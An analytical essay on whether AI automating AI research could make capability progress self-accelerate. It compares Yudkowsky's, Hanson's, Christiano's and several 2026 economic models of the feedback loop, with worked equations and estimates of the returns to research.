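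"Unquestionably" was too strong. A machine that can design a better successor may be able to design only a slightly better one. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, infinitely many of them add up to only twice the first. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, makes a similar objection using computer chess. Chess ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. An AI that needed exponentially more work to keep making equal gains would get little from reinvesting them.

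The chess example is weaker than it looks because ratings use a logarithmic scale, where every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress looks "merely linear" partly because of the scale. Still, exponential inputs don't guarantee exponential results on whatever scale people care about.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge turned Good's idea into a claim about forecasting. People can think through possibilities thousands of times faster than natural selection can try them out, and in *Technological Singularity* Vinge expected machines to bring another such jump in speed. He described the result as a point where "our old models must be discarded". This is close to the conclusion of the numbered argument, although Vinge also expected a runaway, which needs the extra claims.

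### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

Yudkowsky quantified the loop in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. In the passage that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky assumes that "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work", meaning years as the researchers experience them. For human researchers, subjective time is the same as calendar time, so chips double in speed every two years, which is roughly Moore's law.

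Suppose that AI systems of human ability take over chip design and run on the best chips available. They take two years to double chip speed for the first time. They then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to four years.

The table compares this with two less generous assumptions. In the middle column, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. In the right-hand column, the researchers spend half of the first two years thinking and half waiting for factories and tests, and only the thinking gets faster.

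| Doubling | Equal research each time | Twice the research each time | Half thinking, half waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 24 | 13.5 |
| Total | 45 | 96 | 70.5 |

Yudkowsky's result depends on the unstated assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the last, the researchers' increasing speed only offsets the increasing work, and chips keep improving at the old two-year pace indefinitely. The graph would then show no change in the trend even though the feedback loop was complete.

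Yudkowsky posted a version of the argument to a futurist mailing list in November 1996, and the economist Robin Hanson immediately questioned the assumption. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for why computer power should double every two subjective years. Hanson was right to ask, because Moore's law described doublings in calendar time, during a period when the industry's research effort was itself growing.

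How fast research effort on chips grew therefore matters a lot. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper notes that Intel put exponentially more researcher hours and money into successive generations of chips, but that computing power doubled faster than this investment did. The research needed per doubling therefore rose by less than a factor of two, so researchers running on the chips they design would speed up somewhat, though less than in Yudkowsky's series.

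The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* cites contrary evidence from a 2013 study of industries with exponentially falling costs, in which production doubled in less time than costs took to halve. If production is a fair measure of effort, each halving took more than twice the effort of the one before, and researchers running on their own products would make progress more and more slowly. Factory output is a poor measure of research effort, so the Intel comparison is probably more relevant, but neither piece of evidence comes from AI.

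If the researchers have to wait for factories, doublings never take less than twelve months, so chip speed never becomes infinite. It settles into a new exponential trend, doubling about twice as often as before. The fourth doubling would arrive in just under six years, rather than the eight predicted by extending the old trend. After four years, when Yudkowsky's series predicts infinite speed, chips would run at only a little more than four times their original speed.

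Yudkowsky uses the series to support only a qualitative claim, that chips should improve faster than before if the researchers can speed themselves up. He repeats the example in the 2013 paper with 18-month doublings, which reach infinity after 36 months, and adds that one might not believe the number, or even the shape of the curve. Chalmers writes that the laws of physics probably rule out infinite speed, though human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

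In his 1996 essay, Yudkowsky also forecast a singularity by 2021, relying on extrapolated hardware trends. He later marked the essay obsolete. The argument that an old curve may fail doesn't establish when it will fail, so a forecaster who wants a date still needs another basis for it.

### The Lucas critique

Economists call the general form of this argument the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Yudkowsky retells Lucas's main example, the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. It seemed that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could lower unemployment by tolerating more inflation. But the pattern came from a time when the Fed was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed stopped trying, employers and workers began to expect inflation and plan for it, and the curve shifted. In the 1970s the United States had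 high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

The Phillips curve had accurately described the past. It failed because it depended on people's expectations, which depended on the policy the Fed was changing. Lucas proposed modeling whatever stays fixed when the policy changes, such as people's preferences and available technology.

Capability plotted against calendar date has the same weakness. Researchers cause progress, and the date can stand in for them only while research effort follows its usual path. Yudkowsky describes asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law smoothly past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. He wanted to know why chips would still double on the old schedule if minds that powerful could design them. Kurzweil seemed to suggest, on the spot, that chips might get harder to improve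 at the same rate as the designers got better.

Yudkowsky has a good answer. Chips may well get harder to improve, but the difficulty would have to jump just when AI systems started doing the research, and by just enough to cancel their advantage. If it had been rising that steeply all along, human designers would have had to double their effort for each doubling under Moore's law, and Intel's investment grew more slowly than that.

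The analogy does not extend to the remedy. Forecasting from the amount of research instead of the date requires estimating how much research each gain in capability takes, which nobody records directly. Yudkowsky admits that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error. So even when a forecaster knows that the simple curve omits something important, a model that tries to include it may forecast worse.

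### Hanson's case for relying on past patterns

That risk was central to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson wrote that "It is easy, way too easy, to generate new mechanisms", and that the way to judge them is to test them on things people already know a lot about. Nobody can observe a "difficulty curve" directly, as they can count the transistors on a chip.

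Psychology offers some support for this attitude. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than by thinking through the steps, and thinking through the steps in more detail makes them more optimistic and less accurate. Psychologists call predicting from similar past cases the outside view and predicting from the details of the current case the inside view.

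Hanson also pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools. Bursts of mutual improvement are part of ordinary growth, and they usually end quickly.

Yudkowsky replied in *The Weak Inside View* that a causal account can beat a "surface" extrapolation if it goes deeper and the evidence for it is lopsided enough. "Human thought was a primary causal force in producing Moore's Law", he wrote, so better minds running a million times faster ought to change the rate. A reader objected that the two of them were arguing about exactly whether the evidence is lopsided enough, and in which direction.

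In *Whence Your Abstractions?* Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to explain the difference between predicting from past cases and predicting from a mechanism. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Someone who knows how the poison acts on nerves and muscles can predict his death without ever having seen hemlock kill anyone. Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts of growth economics, so they were not arbitrary, and that they already covered systems in which growth feeds on itself.

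None of this justifies extending a straight line. Hanson based an outside view on earlier jumps in the world's growth rate, such as those from farming and industry, and expected another. Kurzweil used Moore's law and got a smooth exponential. Another participant in these discussions chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which have never come true. All three relied on past patterns, and the disagreement about which pattern to use is at least as bad as the disagreement about causes.

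Yudkowsky's most persuasive example is an extreme one, in which minds run a million times faster than ours. They would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It is very hard to believe that they would need the usual 18 months to design the next generation of chips, so the old trend has to bend somewhere between human speed and a million times human speed. The example doesn't show where, and current AI systems help researchers much less evenly than a sped-up person would.

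Hanson's warning remains relevant in one respect, since Titotal made essentially the same complaint about the *AI 2027* timelines model: a plausible story about feedback had taken the place of evidence for a particular curve. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to widen the error bars around the old trend, but a much weaker reason to believe any specific superexponential replacement.

### Christiano's continuous speed-up

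In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version. That version would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast, so the world would speed up in stages. Christiano therefore expected signs of the acceleration in advance. He made a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

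This claim is helpful to a forecaster with a fitted curve because it implies that the old straight line will fail gradually. If the forecaster keeps measuring, they can see the trend bend and adjust the forecast.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the inference that a slightly worse technology has slightly smaller effects. The nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but that gave no useful warning. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the one that flew. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, contained little new technology but still broke the trend in Go performance.

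Yudkowsky also doubted that world output would show the change in time. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but regulatory approval takes most of the time before anyone gets the vaccine, so the economy could stay on trend until very late.

Much of the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky concerned chimpanzees. Human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, but people have vastly more effect on the world, so a small improvement seems to have had an enormous result. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful in the way that people are, whereas AI developers work directly on usefulness, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was dismissing the most relevant evidence and then assuming smoothness again.

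Christiano's view looks stronger for AI research than for the world economy. Research consists of many tasks that AI can take over a few at a time, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a regulator. METR's November finding that the pace at Anthropic picked up while people were still doing a good part of the work also fits his view. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who never denied that weaker systems would come first.

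Continuous change may still leave little time to react. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A forecaster also has to notice the bend in the curve before reacting to it, and the worked superexponential curves suggest that noticing it could take more than three doublings.

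### Feedback that old trends already contain

Yudkowsky's chip example starts with human researchers who work at a constant speed, but real chip designers used computers, and each generation of computers helped them design the next. By 2013 the largest Core i7 processor had more than two billion transistors, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody could design such a chip without a machine's help. If the historical trend already includes the benefit of better tools, AI may be just the next tool, and the trend may continue to hold.

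Kurzweil worked out a simple version of this in the *Singularity Is Near* appendix. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge and $V$ the speed of its computers. Computers get faster in proportion to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to the speed of computers:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V = c_1 c_2 W.$$

This feedback loop produces ordinary exponential growth, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is not evidence that the process behind it lacks feedback. Kurzweil then added growing spending on computers to the model, which makes knowledge grow faster than exponentially but not reach infinity at any finite date. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he described a similar speedup in the historical record, saying that the price-performance of computing took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two in the middle, and less than one by the time he was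 speaking.

Yudkowsky's researchers live under a slightly different equation. Chips improve by a fixed percentage for each unit of research, and the research now also goes $V$ times as fast, so the speed appears twice:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = kV^2, \qquad V(t) = \frac{V_0}{1 - kV_0t}.$$

The denominator reaches zero at a finite time, so $V$ goes to infinity there, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This growth equation has just one more factor of $V$ than the equation for ordinary exponential growth. Showing that feedback exists is therefore not enough to tell which kind of growth to expect, because that depends on how strong the feedback is.

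The objection is right about history, but the old curve holds only if the feedback stays as strong as it was. The feedback should get stronger as AI does a larger share of the work. If AI did half of a project instantly, the project would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. These figures are upper limits, because real AI systems are not instant and the tasks left until last are probably the hardest. But they show why a trend could look steady through decades of useful tools. People still had to do a large part of the work, so their time limited how much the tools could speed up a project, and automation removes that limit.

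### One variable among several inputs

In all of these arguments, "capability" is a single quantity that research both produces and uses. Hanson's first point in 1996 was an objection to this assumption. A faster chip is not the same as a smarter researcher, and Chalmers likewise holds that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

Yudkowsky thinks that ignoring these distinctions makes the argument too cautious. He expects adding more researchers to help least, since some work can't be finished sooner by dividing it among more people. Faster or larger minds should help more, and better-designed minds most of all. Hanson's models of an economy run by copies of human minds counted only the number of workers, so Yudkowsky considered their growth rates far too low. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean treating it as negligible,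 and that models usually have to leave out important factors. That is fair, and it applies equally to a model in which capability is the only input.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio doubts that the capability AI companies measure is the kind that research needs. Salvaggio notes that companies train models heavily on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, and that gains there may not carry over to the rest of research. Salvaggio cites a test from summer 2026 in which models received the research questions behind unpublished papers and had to answer them by running their own experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The models handled the engineering but did badly at judging which ideas to test and when to give up on one. If that gap persists, a rising time horizon would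 feed back into research less than the chip example suggests.

Other inputs matter too, and some don't come from research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, into three parts. Each year, better hardware multiplies it by about 1.5, larger investment by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3, for a combined factor of about 11.

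If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else, algorithms would contribute a factor of 9 a year instead of 3, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year. On a logarithmic chart, the line would become 45% steeper, which would invalidate a forecast based on the old slope. If algorithms were the only input, the slope would double.

If investment stopped growing at the same time, effective compute would grow 13.5-fold a year, close to the original 11-fold rate. The chart would look almost the same as before, even though AI would be doing much of the research and investment would be flat. A change in one input is enough to make an old curve unreliable, but predicting the new curve requires assumptions about all the other inputs. Genewein and colleagues consider recursive improvement the one factor that could make growth faster than exponential. They also note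 that frictions usually bend such curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity, and that nobody knows where those frictions will begin for AI research.

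## How strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating

The feedback in AI research could be as strong as in Yudkowsky's chip equation, only as strong as in Kurzweil's, or weaker than both. Most economists who have tried to work out how strong it is start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

### Jones's equation

Applied to AI, the equation describes how research improves algorithmic efficiency, $A$:

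$$\dot A = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\dot A$ is how much efficiency improves per unit of time, $R$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant that depends on the units. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much adding parallel effort speeds up progress. It is usually below one, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41% faster.

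The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If $\beta$ is zero, a given amount of effort always raises efficiency by the same percentage. If $\beta$ is one, the same effort adds a fixed absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage as efficiency grows.

With any $\beta$ above zero, a fixed research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth. Algorithmic efficiency has still grown roughly exponentially, on this account because companies kept hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed an ever-larger research effort.

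Once AI does research, the pace of progress depends on the total elasticity, $E$, which is the percentage by which $\dot A$ rises when $A$ is 1% higher. It includes every way better algorithms help or hinder later research, with outside inputs such as staff and chips held fixed. Growth slows if $E$ is below one, is exponential if $E$ is exactly one, and keeps speeding up if $E$ is above one, which is self-sustaining acceleration. While $E$ stays constant, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1-E}$ times as long as the one before.

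| Total elasticity | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until efficiency is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.15 | 10% shorter | 10 times the first doubling |
| 2 | Half as long | Twice the first doubling |

The bottom row shows Yudkowsky's chip series. The row above it uses the 10% speed-up that *AI 2027* assumed for time horizons, and it needs an elasticity only 0.15 above one. A fairly small error in measuring the feedback can therefore change the forecast from slowing progress to infinite progress.

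### Adding AI to the research

If only people do research, $E$ is just $1-\beta$, which is below one. Cunningham and colleagues add the loop from AI capability back to research. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. The same training compute then yields a more capable model, and capability rises by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent. Each percent of capability raises research effort by $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ percent, and each percent of effort raises $\dot A$ by $\lambda$ percent. Multiplying these steps together and adding the old term gives

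$$E = (1-\beta) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}.$$

Setting $E > 1$, moving the $1-\beta$ across and dividing by $\beta$ gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The fraction $\lambda/\beta$, the return to research, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort goes up by 1% and stays there. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, each year's extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so $\lambda/\beta$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The fraction can therefore be calculated without measuring $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately.

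Burtsev (2026) independently reached a closely related condition in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev divides the boost that a gain in AI ability gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. It corresponds to the average number of new neutrons per neutron in Fermi's pile. A small gain leads to a larger gain in the next generation of models if the number is above one, and to a smaller gain if it is below one.

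### Putting numbers in

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at one. By the estimate they use, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and research staff and experimental compute have each grown at roughly the same rate.

The forecast measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and treats each additional point as the same proportional gain in capability. Across past models, multiplying training compute by $e$ (about 2.72) came with a gain of roughly 6.5 points. The forecast assumes that better algorithms help a model exactly as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, so multiplying algorithmic efficiency by $e$ also adds about 6.5 points, and doubling it adds about 4.5.

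That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no direct evidence. So they calculate how large it would have to be:

$$1 \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon_{R,C} > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15.$$

For progress to keep accelerating, one extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

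The 15% threshold has a more intuitive explanation. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points, and seven gains of 15% compound to roughly a threefold increase in research effort. At the threshold, a year's improvement in algorithms would by itself supply the threefold increase in effort that companies have so far got by hiring people and buying chips.

For a rough idea of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 along with Anthropic's coding agent, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They take the uplift at the start of that period to be about nil. By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is

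$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087,$$

or about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point over the same span, the uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

With 9%, the product is $1 \times 0.087 \times 6.5$, or about 0.56. A loop this strong would not sustain acceleration alone, but it would still greatly amplify gains in efficiency. Each 1% of extra efficiency leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. If staff and chips kept growing at a steady rate, efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic in November is therefore compatible with feedback well below the threshold.

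### How far to trust the 15% and the 9%

The 15% depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and estimates of that growth vary widely. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the threshold changes with them as follows if everything else stays the same.

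| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold figure covers the whole process of making a model, while the 2.5-fold figure covers only the first and largest stage of training, at the scale of the leading models. With the tenfold figure, the threshold drops below 9% and the conclusion reverses, because the feedback loop would already be strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

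The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Companies publish staff numbers but not how many staff do research, and outsiders don't know how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI models. The 6.5 figure also does not hold if better algorithms are not interchangeable with more compute, and there is evidence that many of them help large training runs far more than small ones.

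The 9% relies on the engineers' fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. That figure comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead is that of a different model, Opus 4.8, so the two numbers may not match. More importantly, the engineers were describing their own output, and research also needs chips. If people's work had a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold uplift in their output would raise total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

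Cunningham and colleagues also give an indirect way to estimate the response. From older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer, they infer that an extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI gives the response. A response of 15% would require a share of at least one half, and a response of 9% would require between 30% and 60%. Even the share needed for 9% seems implausibly high for most of the period since early 2025, so 9% is probably too high as an average.

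But an average over that period is a poor guide to the current response. AI research benefited a good deal from the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but not at all from the one between GPT-1 and GPT-2. As recently as early 2025, the best-known trial found that AI tools were slowing programmers down. If the whole fourfold uplift arrived during the last eight of the 16 points, the recent response would be 17% a point, which is above the threshold.

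Compute allocation also suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company is unlikely to have done this unless extra AI labor had become much more useful. The feedback still seems too weak to keep progress accelerating, but the figures behind that conclusion are very rough.

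### The returns parameter r

In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson avoided the hardest of the three factors by assuming that AI already does all of the research. Their report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concerns acceleration that comes from software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles as well. The last two factors in the condition then multiply to one, and all that remains is

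$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

The return to research, $r$, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. A forecaster who knew $r$ would know whether fully automated research could keep accelerating, but not whether today's partly automated research does.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, using the number of published papers to measure research input. The central estimate was above one in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and included values below one.

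They also collected figures for a second approach, using OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. They estimate that compute makes up two thirds of research costs, and weighting it by that share gives total input growth of about 1.15. Efficiency roughly tripled each year, a continuous rate of about 1.1, and dividing that by input growth gives an $r$ of roughly 0.96.

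Neither approach measures the inputs well. A count of language papers leaves out work in other fields that language models rely on. For example, residual connections, which pass information past a layer of the network, came largely from computer vision. OpenAI's payroll also excludes the university research its researchers learned from. Ho and Whitfill think university research has probably grown more slowly than company research. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of $r$.

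Data on output are no better, because researchers usually have only an average growth rate for efficiency instead of a year-by-year record. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* identifies computer chess as a rare exception, since the developers of the chess program Stockfish estimate how much each update improves its play. However, chess programs are very different from language models.

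Estimates of $r$ also apply only to the range of effort in the data. Jones wrote his equation for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but forecasters apply it to a research workforce that might grow a thousandfold in a few years. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* accounts for one likely change by letting $r$ fall as software approaches its maximum possible efficiency. Ho and Whitfill also point out that if experiments need chips and the supply of chips stays fixed, $r$ should be about a third as large, which puts all of their estimates below one.

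Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. A probability far from 50% is hard to defend because the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

### The loop through revenue and chips

All of this assumes a fixed supply of chips, but better AI also earns money, and AI companies spend much of it on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues observe that this is already happening at individual companies and doesn't require AI to transform the wider economy first. The leading companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending, so the loop depends partly on how much investors will provide when a better model appears.

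Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out the condition for any number of connected loops. For example, suppose there are two stocks, algorithm quality and chips, and a 1% increase in either raises the yearly addition to itself by 0.7% and the yearly addition to the other by 0.4%. Neither stock can sustain acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below one. But if both stocks are 1% larger, the yearly addition to each rises by 1.1%, so together they accelerate.

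In general, one writes all the percentages in a square table,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

and finds its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole set of stocks feeds on itself once they are growing in balance. Growth keeps accelerating if the eigenvalue is above one. Here it is 1.1.

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of the economic loops are added to that of the research loop. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the economic loops must contribute more than 0.44 for progress to keep accelerating. Checking whether they do requires estimating five more elasticities, including how much revenue a more capable model brings in, and there is little evidence for most of them.

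Davidson and colleagues calibrated a model of the whole economy. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about this work, reports that growth in the model becomes explosive once AI can do 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. Automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because research has historically yielded unusually large improvements in chips.

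The low figure of 13% depends on how the model combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues assume that enough of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. If all output came from such tasks and AI did 13% of them, a millionfold increase in AI labor would raise output about sixfold, and further increases would keep raising it without limit. In most real production, the tasks that only people can do would begin to limit output. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but argue that AI could still avoid the limit if it took over new tasks quickly enough.

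Their best-known result is a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and they call it illustrative. They also warn that the explosion could take many decades if feedback is only slightly above the threshold.

Adding these loops makes acceleration more likely but probably slower to arrive, because a company can install a better algorithm much sooner than anyone can build a chip factory. The same Forethought piece that gave the software loop a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration alone gave 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. The 50% is probably the most relevant of the three for forecasting the next two or three years, since only the software loop can repeat several times in that period.

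### More AI researchers or better ones

Jones's equation represents research effort as a single quantity, so it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. It also implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one.

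Some evidence comes from METR, whose researchers had AI agents work on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but more or less stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% speedup.

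Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability, $\alpha$, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. This differs from algorithmic efficiency in the earlier equations, which concerns the compute needed to train a model. Greater efficiency is like having more AI researchers, but the share of the job they can do grows only with capability.

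If only efficiency improves, research eventually hits a ceiling. With $L$ human researchers and unlimited AI labor on the automated tasks, the most research anyone can get done is

$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If it can't at all, $\sigma$ is zero, and automating half of the tasks at most doubles research, as in the simple example of a half-automated project. Tadepalli uses 0.61. The ceiling is then about six times the human-only level when AI can do half the tasks, and more than 350 times when it can do 90%.

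Improving capability alone raises the ceiling on research output but doesn't add the AI labor needed to reach it. If a fixed stock of chips does the work of three times the human staff, total research can never exceed four times the human-only level, however many kinds of task AI learns to do, because the chips only divide their time among more tasks.

Acceleration therefore continues only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the overall rate. Tadepalli defines a separate version of $r$ for each, and both must exceed one.

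To estimate the return for capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that the share of research tasks longer than a given length falls by a fixed proportion each time the length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon then removes the same proportion of the tasks that still need a person. With horizons doubling every four to seven months, the estimated return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return for efficiency, based on published estimates of algorithmic progress, is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

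In simulations that drew every input from its range of uncertainty, acceleration sustained itself 49% of the time. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%.

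The 49% is compatible with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues that feedback is still too weak. They studied the loop as it has worked since early 2025, while Tadepalli projected where it is heading if capability and efficiency keep improving at their past rates. The similarity between a return of 1.07 and Cunningham and colleagues' return of one adds little support for either figure, because both are based on the same small set of estimates of algorithmic progress, and an error in those would affect both.

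The high return for capability, 3.45, faces the same objection as METR-based forecasts of dates. It is too high if horizons grow more slowly on real research than on METR's tasks. But it would have to fall by about 70% before capability became the weaker side, and this error alone seems unlikely to be that large. Tadepalli's model also covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so it doesn't show whether a shortage of chips for training or experiments would stop the loop first.

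### What a forecaster can do with the condition

Cunningham and colleagues write that arguably the most important empirical task in this area is to estimate the three-factor product, track it, and extrapolate when it might cross one. AI companies hold most of the data. The most important missing data are how much training compute recent models used, how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and how much of their technical progress comes from AI. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

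Watching a capability curve is no substitute for estimating the reproduction number. Burtsev shows that more staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so progress can be fast even when feedback is well below the threshold. A reproduction number slightly above one may at first be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year for AI. Companies also learn from one another, so, as in the two-stock example, two companies could each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone but 1.1 together. Anthropic could miss this if it calculated the product only from its own data.

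The product can also fall back below one after crossing it. AI may be much better at some improvements than at others, and the easy ones can run out. For example, if the code that runs a model's arithmetic already uses half of a chip's full speed, AI can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt and expect it to be common.

Even a reliable measurement above one would not settle the date, partly because the equations assume that each improvement immediately helps with the next. Real companies have to train and test a new model first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this delay, the generation time, strongly affects how any intelligence explosion would unfold, and that infinite growth is harder to reach than the economic models suggest. As in the chip example with waiting, a minimum generation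 time rules out infinite capability, though growth can still be faster than exponential forever. Burtsev finds a similar limit. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a new model every six months, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most 2.25 a year, no matter how much research the company does between models.

The remaining uncertainty is about how far above one the product is. If research is fully automated with no delays, efficiency initially triples each year, and $\beta$ equals one, then a return of 1.5 makes efficiency infinite after about two years. With Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, this takes about thirteen years, and with 0.95 it never happens. Tadepalli's interval for the efficiency return includes all three values.

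## What could weaken the feedback or slow the trend

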